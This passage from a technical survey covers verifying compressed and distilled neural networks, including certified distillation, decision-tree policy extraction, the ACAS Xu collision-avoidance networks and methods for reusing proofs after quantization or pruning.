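The students' smaller size explains only a little of the gap. A ResNet50 student with a ResNet50 teacher still reached only 42.2% at a pixel change of 0.003. Some students beat their teachers, mostly when the teachers had no robustness training. One such student scored 32.7% against its teacher's 24.6%, though its plain accuracy was lower (60.0% against 77.6%). Another student, already trained on ordinary images before distillation, beat its robust teacher at the smallest change tested, 0.001 (65.3% against 61.9%), but fell behind at 0.003 (50.4% against 59.4%).

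### Certified students of uncertified teachers

A student can also have a certificate that its teacher lacks. De Palma (*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, 2026) and Melis and colleagues both start with adversarially trained teachers, which are hard to certify, and train the student by combining imitation of the teacher with certified training.

In Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, the loss is

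(1 − α) × (imitation loss) + α × (interval loss).

The imitation loss compares the student's output on an attacked image with the teacher's output on the original image. The interval loss is the cross-entropy computed from the worst scores that the interval bounds allow. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, instead matches the values that enter the last layer. After training, a complete verifier checks the student image by image, within a time limit.

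| Method | Dataset and change per pixel | Teacher under attack | Teacher certified | Student under attack | Student certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | MNIST, 0.3 | 93.83% | about 0% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| AD-CERT | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41% | about 0% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CC-Dist | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 73.26% | 1.2% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CC-Dist | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 34.17% | 17.4% | 32.30% | 32.6% |

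(CC-Dist's certified figures cover only the first 500 test images, which is how one of them can exceed accuracy under attack.)

The largest contrast is on MNIST with a radius of 0.3, where each pixel can change by up to 30% of its range. The student's certified accuracy is 93.98% and the teacher's is about 0%. But the teacher's figure means only that the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The teacher resisted attacks on 93.83% of the images, so it may be nearly as robust as the student and just harder to verify.

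Ten images are also a small sample. Melis and colleagues report about 0% for their TinyImageNet teacher too, while De Palma certified 17.4% of 500 images for a teacher trained in a similar way. At that rate, a sample of ten would contain no certifiable image about 15% of the time.

The students' certificates come from their own training and verification. On MNIST at radius 0.3, training with interval bounds alone, without a teacher, gives a certified accuracy of 93.80%, 0.18 points below AD-CERT. De Palma's comparison on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 isolates the teacher's contribution more cleanly. Adding the teacher raised certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4% and plain accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6%. At 8/255 it made no clear difference to certified accuracy. When Melis and colleagues reduced the weight α on the interval loss too far, certified accuracy fell sharply, even though this gave more weight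 to imitating the teacher.

Making a student easy to verify can greatly reduce its accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the AD-CERT student classifies 53.7% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 73.6% for its teacher. The main experiments in both studies use the same architecture for teacher and student, so they don't test smaller students.

A student doesn't inherit its teacher's certificate. In *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (2022), the teacher is certified through randomized smoothing, and the student learns to match its outputs on images with random noise. This speeds up training, but the student's certified radius must still be calculated from its own smoothed classifier.

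### Distilling a network in order to verify it

If a network is too complex to verify, an engineer can distill it into a simpler one that a verifier can handle, then deploy the simpler network. Shriver, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification*, automated this with a tool called R4V, which removes or shrinks layers of a trained network and then trains the simplified network to imitate the original. They state that the two networks are not guaranteed to compute the same function.

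One test of R4V used DAVE-2, a network that steers a car from camera images. Each of ten properties required the steering angle to stay within 10 degrees of the correct one when no pixel value in a given test image changed by more than 2. On the original network, the verifier Neurify ran for an average of 5.6 hours per property without proving or disproving any of them.

| Layers removed | Neurons left | Mean squared difference from original | Verdicts on ten properties |
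|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82,669 | 0 | 10 unknown |
| 2 fully connected | 81,405 | 0.003 | 10 proved |
| 2 convolutional | 77,933 | 0.005 | 6 proved, 3 unknown, 1 timed out |
| 4 convolutional | 56,621 | 0.008 | 10 proved |
| All but one | 11 | 0.062 | 10 proved |

Removing two fully connected layers, which held 1.5% of the neurons, changed ten results from unknown to proved. Removing two convolutional layers eliminated more neurons but helped less, so the choice of layers matters more than the number of neurons removed.

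The 11-neuron network shows that these proofs are weak evidence that a network can steer. The verifier proved all ten properties in seconds, but a network that small can hardly recognize a road. It probably outputs nearly the same angle for every image, as a policy with all its weights deleted would, and that satisfies a property whenever the correct angle is close to that output.

The proofs apply if an engineer deploys the simplified network. They don't cover the original, because a mean squared difference of 0.003 is an average and the two networks may differ more on some inputs. Failures don't carry over either. For a simplified version of DroNet, a network that steers a drone, Shriver and colleagues report that 8 properties were true and 12 false. The original could still satisfy all 12 of the false ones. Some of them may also hold for the simplified network, because the verifier was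 incomplete, meaning it could fail to prove a true property, and Shriver and colleagues judged at least the steering properties by whether its computed bounds fell within the allowed range.

Closed-loop proofs depend heavily on how steeply a controller's output changes with its input. In *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems*, Fan, Huang and colleagues observed that a network's Lipschitz constant, which bounds this steepness, can play a major role in computing reachable sets. They therefore developed a distillation method that reduces both the imitation error and the student's Lipschitz constant.

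In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) describe a method that computes two directions at each training step, one that reduces the imitation error and one that reduces the Lipschitz constant. If the two are compatible, the weights move halfway between them. If they conflict, the weights move in the direction that best reduces the imitation error without changing the Lipschitz constant. Fan, Huang and colleagues also offer this distillation as an optional step in a reachability tool, where it replaces the controller with one that is easier to analyse.

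*Cocktail* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) measures how much a lower Lipschitz constant helps. It combines several controllers into a mixture whose weights depend on the system's state. Existing tools couldn't verify the mixture, so the paper distills it into a single network in two ways. One student learned by plain imitation, while the other also trained on attacked observations, with a penalty on large network weights.

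For a simulated oscillator, the second method lowered the Lipschitz constant from 20.5 to 7.6. Wang and colleagues then computed an invariant set, a set of safe states that the system never leaves if it starts inside. This took about 11 hours for the plain student and 32 minutes for the student trained with the second method. In a system with three state variables, the analysis of the plain student crashed after 12 steps, while the analysis of the other student finished within minutes and proved 15 steps safe.

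That second proof covers only 15 steps, while the simulations run for 100, and it starts from a box containing one four-millionth of the possible starting states. Wang and colleagues also found that formal analysis of the controllers under attack was still too imprecise to be useful, so they estimated robustness by simulating 500 random starts. The more robust students stayed safe in 96% to 98.8% of those runs.

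### Extracting a decision tree

The student doesn't have to be a neural network. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) use a method called VIPER to distill policies into decision trees, which select an action by applying a series of simple tests to the state.

1. Let the current policy control the system and record the states it visits. The first round uses the neural network, and later rounds use the latest tree.
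2. Label each state with the action that the network would choose.
3. Resample the states so that those where a wrong action could cost the most reward appear most often.
4. Train a new tree on the sample, repeat the process, and keep the best tree.

The tree's own runs matter because its mistakes can lead to states that the network never visits. The states are resampled because some mistakes are far worse than others. In the cart-pole task, where a policy balances a pole on a moving cart, one wrong push can drop the pole and lose all later reward. A tree could agree with the network on 99% of states and still fail because it chooses the wrong action in the few states where a mistake drops the pole.

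VIPER's safety proof comes from verifying the decision tree itself. Its theory bounds the total reward that a policy loses by imitating the network, but this bound doesn't transfer a safety property from the network to the tree. The bound also applies to a version of the method with a convex training loss, which decision trees don't have.

One of the tasks was a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen has to keep a ball in play. The ball and paddle move in straight lines between bounces, and each branch of the tree ends in a fixed action, so the system is linear within each of a finite number of regions. A solver can therefore search all of its possible paths. Bastani and colleagues used the solver to check whether every ball starting in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps, which would mean that the policy never loses.

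The solver found a counterexample in which the tree missed the ball, even though the tree had earned a perfect reward in tests. Making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem, so the proof that the tree never loses applies to a slightly easier game. The result does not show whether the original network would have missed the same ball.

One of the cart-pole proofs covers only the first ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. A separate stability proof uses a more accurate approximation. Even when a policy is easy to verify, the reliability of a closed-loop certificate depends on how accurately the system is modeled.

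### From small verified controllers to a large one

Geng and colleagues use distillation in the reverse direction, verifying small students to support a claim about a large teacher, which remains the controller in use. Closed-loop verifiers can't handle the teacher because it takes images as input. The students imitate the teacher's commands but take a few physical quantities as input, such as position and velocity.

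1. Divide the possible starting states into regions, and use verification-aware distillation to train one or more small controllers.
2. Compute the reachable sets under the small controllers.
3. From 60 random starts in each region, run the large and small controllers separately and record the greatest distance between their paths.
4. Take the 58th smallest of these 60 distances as the bound, and widen the reachable sets by that amount.
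5. Accept a group of starting states as safe if the widened final set lies entirely inside the goal.

The choice of the 58th distance comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If a new start comes from the same distribution as the other 60, its distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 61. The probability that it is no larger than the 58th smallest of the other 60 is therefore at least 58/61, or about 95%.

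This bound replaces a proved bound on the output difference, but it is weaker because it applies to one randomly drawn start, whereas a certificate covers every start in a region. Two of the 60 recorded distances will normally exceed the bound because of how it is chosen. Geng and colleagues state in their theorem that the widened sets contain all of the large controller's paths with 95% probability, but a bound on a single random start can't support a claim about all paths.

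They tested the method on three standard control tasks and compared it with conformal prediction applied directly to the large controller. They simulated ten starts from each group of starting states to estimate which groups were truly safe.

| Task | Safe groups verified, large controller only | Safe groups verified, with several small controllers | "Safe" verdicts that were correct, with several small controllers |
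|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 65.6% | 79.4% | 99.85% |
| Mountain car | 46.9% | 72.1% | 97.93% |
| Cart-pole | 67.0% | 74.5% | 100% |

The small controllers increased the share of safe groups that the method could verify by 8 to 25 percentage points. In the mountain car task, about 2% of the groups it accepted were unsafe in simulation, which is within the 5% the researchers allowed, although a formal proof would allow none.

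A second version bounds the difference between the controllers' commands rather than between their paths. It widens the range of possible commands at every step, so the extra margin accumulates. It verified only 40.5%, 26.6% and 72.4% of the safe groups in the three tasks.

Geng and colleagues acknowledge that sampling from a fixed distribution doesn't provide the exhaustive guarantee of formal verification. The 95% figure doesn't apply if the deployed system starts from a different mix of states, or if an adversary chooses the starting state. An engineer who can deploy the small controllers instead of the image-based one doesn't need the statistical step, because the reachable sets from step 2 already prove where the small controllers can take the modelled system. But the device would then have to measure position and velocity directly, which the image-based controller was partly meant to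 avoid.

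## What happened when a collision-avoidance policy was compressed?

The ACAS Xu networks used as test cases in earlier sections are compressed versions of a collision-avoidance policy. Engineers first computed the policy as a lookup table of over 2 GB, then trained 45 small networks to imitate it. Researchers later found encounters in which the networks steer an aircraft into a collision even under ideal conditions. It is still unclear whether compression caused these failures, because nobody seems to have tested the table on the same encounters.

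### From one table to 45 networks

The table takes the same distance, angles and speeds as the networks, plus the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. For each of 120 million grid states, it holds a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong turn left or right (3 degrees per second). Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, wanted a version below 120 MB that would fit on older certified avionics.

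Julian and colleagues' method is a form of distillation with the table as the teacher. Two advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can change which one the network selects. A network trained to minimize ordinary squared error kept only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories. Julian and colleagues then penalized errors more heavily if those errors lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's, and the network trained this way kept 90–94%.

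This single network needed only 2.4 MB, but running it took 50 times as long as a table lookup. Pruning didn't solve the problem, because errors had doubled by the time 60% of the connections were removed. Julian and colleagues instead trained 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. The set occupies 2 to 3 MB and is slightly faster than the table, because only one network runs at a time.

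The versions were compared in 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise. A near mid-air collision means the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally without vertical separation.

| Version | Near mid-air collisions per 10 million encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversed turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1,472 | 67.1% | 2.7% |
| First set of 45 networks | 1,846 | 56.7% | 4.8% |
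| Final set of 45 networks | 1,451 | 65.1% | 3.1% |

The first set of networks had 25% more near-collisions than the table. Two changes to the training data closed the gap. Networks are continuous functions and fit abrupt jumps badly, so one change removed such a jump from the table's scores and added it back after the network had run. The other accounted for adjustments that the system makes to the scores in flight. The final networks had 21 fewer near-collisions than the table, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

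### What the standard properties leave out

Katz and colleagues wrote ten open-loop properties for these networks, which became a standard test for verifiers. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) checked four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. This made 186 tasks, with 116 seconds allowed for each. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) still uses the networks as a benchmark.

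Property 3, for example, requires a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. A network can satisfy it and still turn too late, or cancel the turn a second later.

A violation doesn't imply a collision either. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. According to *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023), 34 of the 45 networks violate it, and in one of them the violations fill at least 2.35% of the input region the property covers. But the aircraft follows only the advisory with the best score, so which advisory scores worst doesn't directly affect its path.

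Some of the properties are false for the uncompressed policy too. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, checked them on an exact encoding of a larger set of ACAS Xu tables, one for each previous advisory. Properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 each failed on at least two of the five tables. However, properties 1 and 2 concern scores, which the encoding doesn't store, so Boniol and colleagues must have tested a modified version. They applied properties 5 and 7 to all five tables, although the competition checks each on only one network. Still, a perfect copy of those tables would fail the same checks, so passing or failing them is poor evidence of whether compression preserved the policy.

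### Searching backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the networks prevent collisions. They assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that keeps its own speed constant and follows every advisory immediately and exactly. Real encounters are harder, so a system that fails under these assumptions has a serious problem.

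Their method starts from the collisions and works backwards.

1. Divide all possible collision states into small cells by position, speed, heading and most recent advisory. The first attempt used 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, compute every state from which that advisory would have brought the aircraft into the cell one second later.
3. Round these earlier states to a grid and run the networks on them. Discard the states in which the networks would have given a different advisory.
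4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter can end in that cell. If the search reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's operating range, it has found a complete path to a collision.

The rounding in step 3, which Bak and Tran call "quantization", is applied to the positions, speeds and headings before a network receives them. It does not change the network's weights or arithmetic, so their result is not evidence about 8-bit networks.

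The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the encounters on the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still collided.

In the most worrying case, an intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second while the ACAS Xu aircraft flies at 114. Based on their starting positions and speeds, they would pass about 4,250 feet apart if both flew straight. Instead, the networks turn the ACAS Xu aircraft right for almost a minute, which brings it within 254 feet of the intruder.

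Random testing is a poor way to find such failures. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters at equal altitude, and about one in 88,000 ended in a collision. In those collisions, the ACAS Xu aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found an equal-altitude collision in which it flew at 882 feet per second.

They did prove safety under narrower conditions, with the ACAS Xu aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, the original networks can still cause a collision.

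This proof covers only the system with rounded states, so the original networks could still fail within the proved speed range. It also checks the distance between the aircraft only once per second. Two aircraft meeting head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in less than half a second, which could fall between two checks. Bak and Tran note that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

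### Other closed-loop analyses

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, had already covered continuous time, but for a much smaller set of encounters. They fixed the two speeds at 700 and 600 feet per second, put both aircraft at the same altitude, and started each encounter with the intruder 8,000 feet away. They divided the starting states into 198,764 cells and computed reachable sets from each. After 12 days, they had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe, with the other 9.7% undecided.

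Other researchers use star sets, which describe a region by a centre, a list of directions and linear limits on how far to move along them. A linear function maps one star set exactly onto another, so a verifier can follow a region through a ReLU network without losing precision if it splits the set wherever a ReLU could be either on or off. According to Bak and Tran, such methods had verified the ACAS Xu system only in specific scenarios with small sets of starting states. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) reports that even for an open-loop check, property 2, exact reachability analysis timed out on three networks, and a looser analysis could verify only some of the networks.

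In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) studied the networks of a related system that advises aircraft to climb or descend. Their proofs have no time limit. They start from an existing proof that any controller avoids collisions indefinitely if it obeys a control envelope, a set of rules about which advisories are safe in each state. The remaining step is to prove that the network always obeys these rules, which is an open-loop property. The envelope proof doesn't depend on the network, so an engineer who compresses the network has to repeat only the open-loop check.

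For intruders in level flight, the networks passed this check when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend" and failed it for the other six previous advisories. In one failure, the system switches its advisory from climb to descend, which leads to a near-collision six seconds later.

### Did compression cause the collisions?

Bak and Tran show that the compressed ACAS Xu policy is unsafe, but their title could suggest that compression made it so. They don't run the original table on the same encounters, so it might fail too. Outside researchers can't easily run this test. Jia and Rinard (2021) report in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* that they asked for the training data, and the developers said they could not provide it for regulatory reasons.

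The simulations suggest that compression did little harm overall, since the table and the final networks had almost the same number of near-collisions. But similar totals don't mean that both failed in the same encounters. Julian and colleagues show two encounters in which the networks avoid a near-collision and the table doesn't, in one case because the networks alert the aircraft seven seconds earlier. There may be just as many encounters in which the table does better.

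Compression may not be to blame for every collision. In one, the networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range. The networks presumably inherited their range from the table, so the table may well fail in this case too.

Another collision looks more like a compression error. A few seconds before impact, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right just as the intruder's direction passes from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range, so the network can score them differently. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision. A table could avoid the problem by storing the same scores for both angles.

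The uncompressed policy had not been proven safe either. Julian and colleagues evaluated the table by simulation, and Teuber and colleagues report that earlier work had shown the original proposal for ACAS X, the wider family of systems, to be unsafe. The ACAS Xu case is therefore not an example of compression destroying a closed-loop certificate. Someone with access to the table could replay the encounters with it to find out whether compression caused Bak and Tran's collisions.

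### Making every input checkable

Rounding can also be part of the deployed system. Jia and Rinard place a layer in front of the network that rounds every input to the nearest point on the table's grid. The network can then receive only finitely many inputs, so a verifier can run it on all of them.

They trained new networks on an open-source version of the horizontal system, with a grid of 860,672 states for each network. Running the larger of two networks on every state took 0.87 seconds. Checking one standard property, which covers only 60 of these states, took 0.002 seconds, compared with 171 seconds for the interval-based verifier ReluVal. Rounding the inputs added about 2% to the running time.

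After pruning or quantizing such a network, an engineer can run it on the whole grid again and get an exact answer in about a second, however the weights changed. The method works only when there are few inputs, and the deployed system must keep the rounding layer. For closed-loop safety, the engineer must also account for the difference between the true state and the rounded one.

### Storing the network's mistakes

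Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with their own tables. The networks agreed with the tables on 92–99% of the "clear of conflict" states but only 57–70% of the states that call for a turn. Part of this gap may come from differences between the tables, since Boniol's cover about 450 million states and the one used to train the networks has 120 million.

A Safety Net corrects such errors without retraining. Engineers compare the network with the full table over the whole input space and store every disagreement in a small second table. In flight, the system checks the small table first and runs the network only if it finds no entry. The combined system then makes the same decisions as the full table, so any property proved for those decisions still holds, and any mistakes in the full table remain.

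In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built Safety Nets for open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems at DLR, the German Aerospace Center. Their networks matched the tables on 99.65% of the horizontal states and 97.77% of the vertical ones. The complete horizontal system takes up 4.76 MiB, which they describe as almost three orders of magnitude smaller than the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X table would need.

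The comparison is misleading because the open-source systems cover far fewer states than the full one. The horizontal version, for example, fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second. A fairer baseline is the size of that version's own table, which can be calculated from the number of grid points. The Safety Nets store only the chosen advisory, which fits in one byte. A table that also stores the scores needs about four bytes per score.

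| System | Grid points | Safety Net | Plain table, advisories only | Plain table, all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 2.15 million | 4.76 MiB | 2.1 MiB | 41 MiB |
| Vertical | 36.5 million | 222.83 MiB | 35 MiB | 1,250 MiB |

Both Safety Nets are larger than a plain list of the advisories they reproduce, though much of the difference comes from how they were implemented. The stored corrections make up 99.4% of the vertical system's size, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the whole system to about 20 MiB. They also caution that the sizes they report don't predict those of a production system, whose tables would be up to 10,000 times larger.

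The guarantee also depends on where engineers compare the network with the table. Christensen and colleagues compare them only at grid points, so their system, like Jia and Rinard's, has to round every input to the nearest grid point. Because the horizontal grid has one direction every 9 degrees, rounding can shift the direction to an intruder by up to 4.5 degrees, or about 3,900 feet at a distance of 50,000 feet. Julian and colleagues' original table also used the nearest grid point, so rounding need not make the system worse than the table, but a collision analysis has to include it.

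The original Safety Net design, from 2021, avoids this limitation. According to Christensen and colleagues, its designers divided the input space into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to try to prove that the network's possible advisories agreed with the table's throughout each box. Boxes without a proof went into the safety net. This method covers the continuous inputs between grid points, but it requires running a verifier on every box instead of running the network once per point. The designers applied it only to aircraft at the same altitude with fixed speeds.

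### Compressing the table exactly

Boniol and colleagues compress the table with a binary decision diagram instead of a neural network. The diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that merges identical parts. For example, a rule might be true when y is true and at least one of x and z is true. A chart that starts with y can stop immediately if y is false, whereas one that starts with x has to check y on both branches.

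For ACAS Xu, Boniol and colleagues write each state as 30 binary digits, and the diagram branches on one digit at a time until it reaches an advisory. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so large parts of the diagram are identical. They number the states so that moving one step along any dimension changes only one digit, which makes identical parts more common. The order in which the digits are tested also affects the diagram's size. For one table, a better order reduced it from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

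The result matches the table at every grid point by construction, and Boniol and colleagues also checked the generated program against every entry. The sizes below are for one of the five tables, and the times come from tests on 10 million random states on a desktop computer.

| Representation | Size | Average time per decision | Longest time | Same decisions as the table? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
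| Lookup table | 944 MB | 123 µs | 8.0 ms | Yes |
| Neural networks | 0.5 MB | 1.6 µs | 3.0 ms | No |
| Decision diagram | 1.8–2.8 MB | 0.45 µs | 2.6 ms | Yes |

The 944 MB figure includes the scores, which the diagrams omit. A table that stored only the advisories, at one byte each, would need about 90 MB, so the diagrams are 32 to 50 times smaller than a comparable table. All five diagrams together take about 12 MB, which is four to six times as much as the 45 networks but well below Julian and colleagues' limit of 120 MB.

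Exact compression also simplifies verification. To check a property, an engineer builds a second diagram of all states that would violate it and intersects the two diagrams. If the intersection is empty, the property holds for both the table and its compressed version. Otherwise, the intersection contains the actual counterexamples. A property can relate several inputs, for example by requiring the intruder to be slower than the aircraft.

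On a small embedded board, a decision took 7 microseconds on average with the diagram and 514 with a network. ACAS Xu issues one advisory per second, so either is fast enough for a single intruder. Speed matters more with many intruders, and Julian and colleagues expect up to 30 aircraft and hundreds of evaluations per second. But the diagrams can't handle that case, because they store only the best advisory and ACAS Xu combines the scores for different intruders before it chooses one. ACAS Xu also averages scores over several possible states when its sensors are uncertain. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge the limitation for multiple intruders and estimate that adding the scores would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. Christensen and colleagues' networks have the same limitation, because they learn only which advisory is best.

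## How much of the old proof can be reused?

After quantization or light pruning, an engineer can often reuse most of the old proof. After heavy pruning, almost none may be reusable, and after distillation there is usually very little. In all of these cases, the engineer can't assume the old verdict still holds. The methods for reusing proofs check the old steps against the new weights and do new work wherever a step fails, so a wrong guess about what is reusable wastes time but can't produce a false proof. These methods don't need a bound on how far the two networks' outputs differ, so they can help when the margin condition is inconclusive.

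### Stopping halfway through the network

The toy network in the first section comes from the FANC paper, in which Ugare and colleagues reuse a proof at a middle layer of the network. FANC works in four steps.

1. On the original network, find a box of values at a middle layer from which the remaining layers provably satisfy the property. This box is a template.
2. Run one input through the compressed network as far as that layer, and stretch the template to include a small box around the result.
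3. Run the verifier from the middle layer to the output to check that the stretched template still guarantees the property in the compressed network. If it doesn't, discard it.
4. For each input region, compute bounds only as far as the middle layer. If they fall inside a template, the proof is finished. Otherwise, continue to the output as an ordinary verifier would.

In the toy network, a template can bound the two sums that enter the ReLUs. Let the first sum lie between 0.5 and 3.5 and the second between −2 and 0.2. In this box, h₁ is at least 0.5 and h₂ is at most 0.2, so the margin h₁ − 2h₂ is at least 0.1. (The paper's example has different output weights, and its template lets the second sum reach 1.) Now suppose compression changes the weight between x₂ and h₂ from −5 to −6. The paper's three input regions then give these ranges.

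| Input region | First sum, both networks | Second sum, original | Second sum, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ 0 to 0.1, x₂ 0.3 to 0.4 | 1.5 to 2.5 | −2 to −1 | −2.4 to −1.3 |
| x₁ 0.05 to 0.15, x₂ 0.15 to 0.25 | 1 to 2 | −1 to 0 | −1.25 to −0.15 |
| x₁ 0.2 to 0.25, x₂ 0.25 to 0.3 | 2.25 to 2.75 | −0.5 to 0 | −0.8 to −0.25 |

The second and third regions fit inside the template, but the first doesn't, because −2.4 is below −2. FANC would run the centre of the first region, (0.05, 0.35), through the compressed network, where the second sum is −1.85 instead of −1.5. Stretching the template to cover a box that extends 0.6 in each direction around this point lowers its limit to −2.45, so the first region fits too. The stretched template still guarantees a margin of 0.1, because a ReLU turns every negative sum into 0. Proving all three regions now takes one pass through the output layer instead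 of three.

The time saved therefore depends on having many regions for each template. In one of the tests, an attacker can change any 2 × 2 block of pixels arbitrarily, which gives 729 regions for a single MNIST image. FANC's median speed-up over running the same verifier from scratch was 1.55 times for quantized networks and 1.48 times for pruned ones, with maximums of 4.1 and 2.8. These figures don't include the time to build the templates. When Ugare and colleagues included it and measured the total time to verify the original network and one quantized copy, the speed-ups ranged from 0.99 to 2.35 times, and the median of their results is about 1.3. The time spent building templates matters less if an engineer is comparing several compressed versions.

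For the most common form of local robustness, in which every pixel can change slightly, FANC gives no overall speed-up. Each image has only one region, so there are too few proofs for the templates to save more time than they take to create.

The benefit can also disappear abruptly. With 60% of the weights pruned from a seven-layer MNIST network, FANC was 2.8 times as fast as the ordinary verifier. With 70% pruned it was 1.1 times as fast, and with 80% pruned it was slightly slower. An engineer can estimate the chance of a speed-up beforehand by running sample inputs through both networks and measuring how much the values at each layer differ. This doesn't prove anything about other inputs, but the engineer only needs it to decide whether reuse is worth trying.

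*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) later examined templates across different architectures, properties, datasets and training methods. How often the bounds fell inside a template varied widely, and in some cases templates were very unlikely to save any time. Das and colleagues attribute the variation to the number of "jointly stable" neurons, presumably those that stay on one side of zero in all the problems that share a template. Their tool, FastCert, automatically chooses the layers for the templates and skips templates if they are unlikely to help. It was on average 1.3 times as fast as an earlier template method. The study covers reuse between verification problems in general, so its averages may not apply to compressed networks.

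### Starting from the old case splits

FANC can't find counterexamples, and it leaves a property undecided if the underlying verifier can't prove it. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) introduces IVAN, which speeds up complete verifiers instead.

Most complete verifiers use branch and bound. They first compute bounds for the whole problem. If the bounds are inconclusive, they pick an uncertain ReLU and split the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU on and one with it off. They repeat this for each undecided case. The splits form a tree whose leaves are the cases that the verifier could settle.

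The leaves of such a tree cover every combination of ReLU states, whichever network the tree came from. If the property holds at every leaf for the compressed network, it holds for the whole region, so IVAN can skip the intermediate problems and start at the leaves. In Ugare and colleagues' small example, a search from scratch makes four splits and computes bounds nine times, once for the original problem and once for each of the eight cases the splits create. Five of those nine problems are leaves, so reusing the tree reduces the number of bound computations to five.

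Some of the old splits were probably poor choices, and IVAN removes them. It scores each split by the smaller of the two increases it made in the lower bound, one for each new case. If the bound was −7 before the split and −6 and 3 after it, the score is 1. When a score is too low, IVAN deletes the split, keeps the later splits from the case whose bound changed less, and discards those from the other case. In the example this leaves a tree with three leaves, so proving the property takes three bound computations. The scores also guide any new splits that the compressed network needs.

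The speed-ups below compare IVAN's total time with the time to verify each quantized network from scratch. The image classifiers were checked for local robustness and the ACAS Xu networks for their standard rules.

| Network | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 1.9 | 1.5 |
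| CIFAR-10, deep | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| ACAS Xu | 9.5 | 3.1 |

Ugare and colleagues summarize these results as an average (geometric mean) speed-up of 2.4 times for the image classifiers and 3.8 times for ACAS Xu. The gain comes mostly from hard problems. In the best case, IVAN reduced a tree from 345 nodes to 28 and cut the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. Easy problems ran slightly slower because storing the tree takes time.

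IVAN helped less at 8 bits than at 16 in every row, which fits the idea that trees are reusable only while the two networks behave alike. Ugare and colleagues also changed every weight at random. With changes of 2%, IVAN was faster than starting over on all five image classifiers, but with changes of 10% it was slower on four of them. An old tree can contain many splits that no longer help, and the verifier still has to check every leaf. Retraining after compression could easily change a network enough to make reusing the tree slower than starting over.

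For a change to the last layer only, they prove when the old tree is certain to suffice. Put all the weight changes in a matrix E, and let ‖E‖ be the square root of the sum of their squares. If the property compares two outputs, the condition is

‖E‖ ≤ s / (√2 · η),

where s is the smallest margin that the old tree proves and η is the greatest length of the vector of values entering the last layer. This is another form of the margin condition. If s is 0.30 and η is 10, the limit on ‖E‖ is about 0.021. An ACAS Xu output layer has 250 weights, and rounding them to steps of 1/128 can make ‖E‖ as large as 0.062. The theorem would then give no guarantee, although the old tree might still work.

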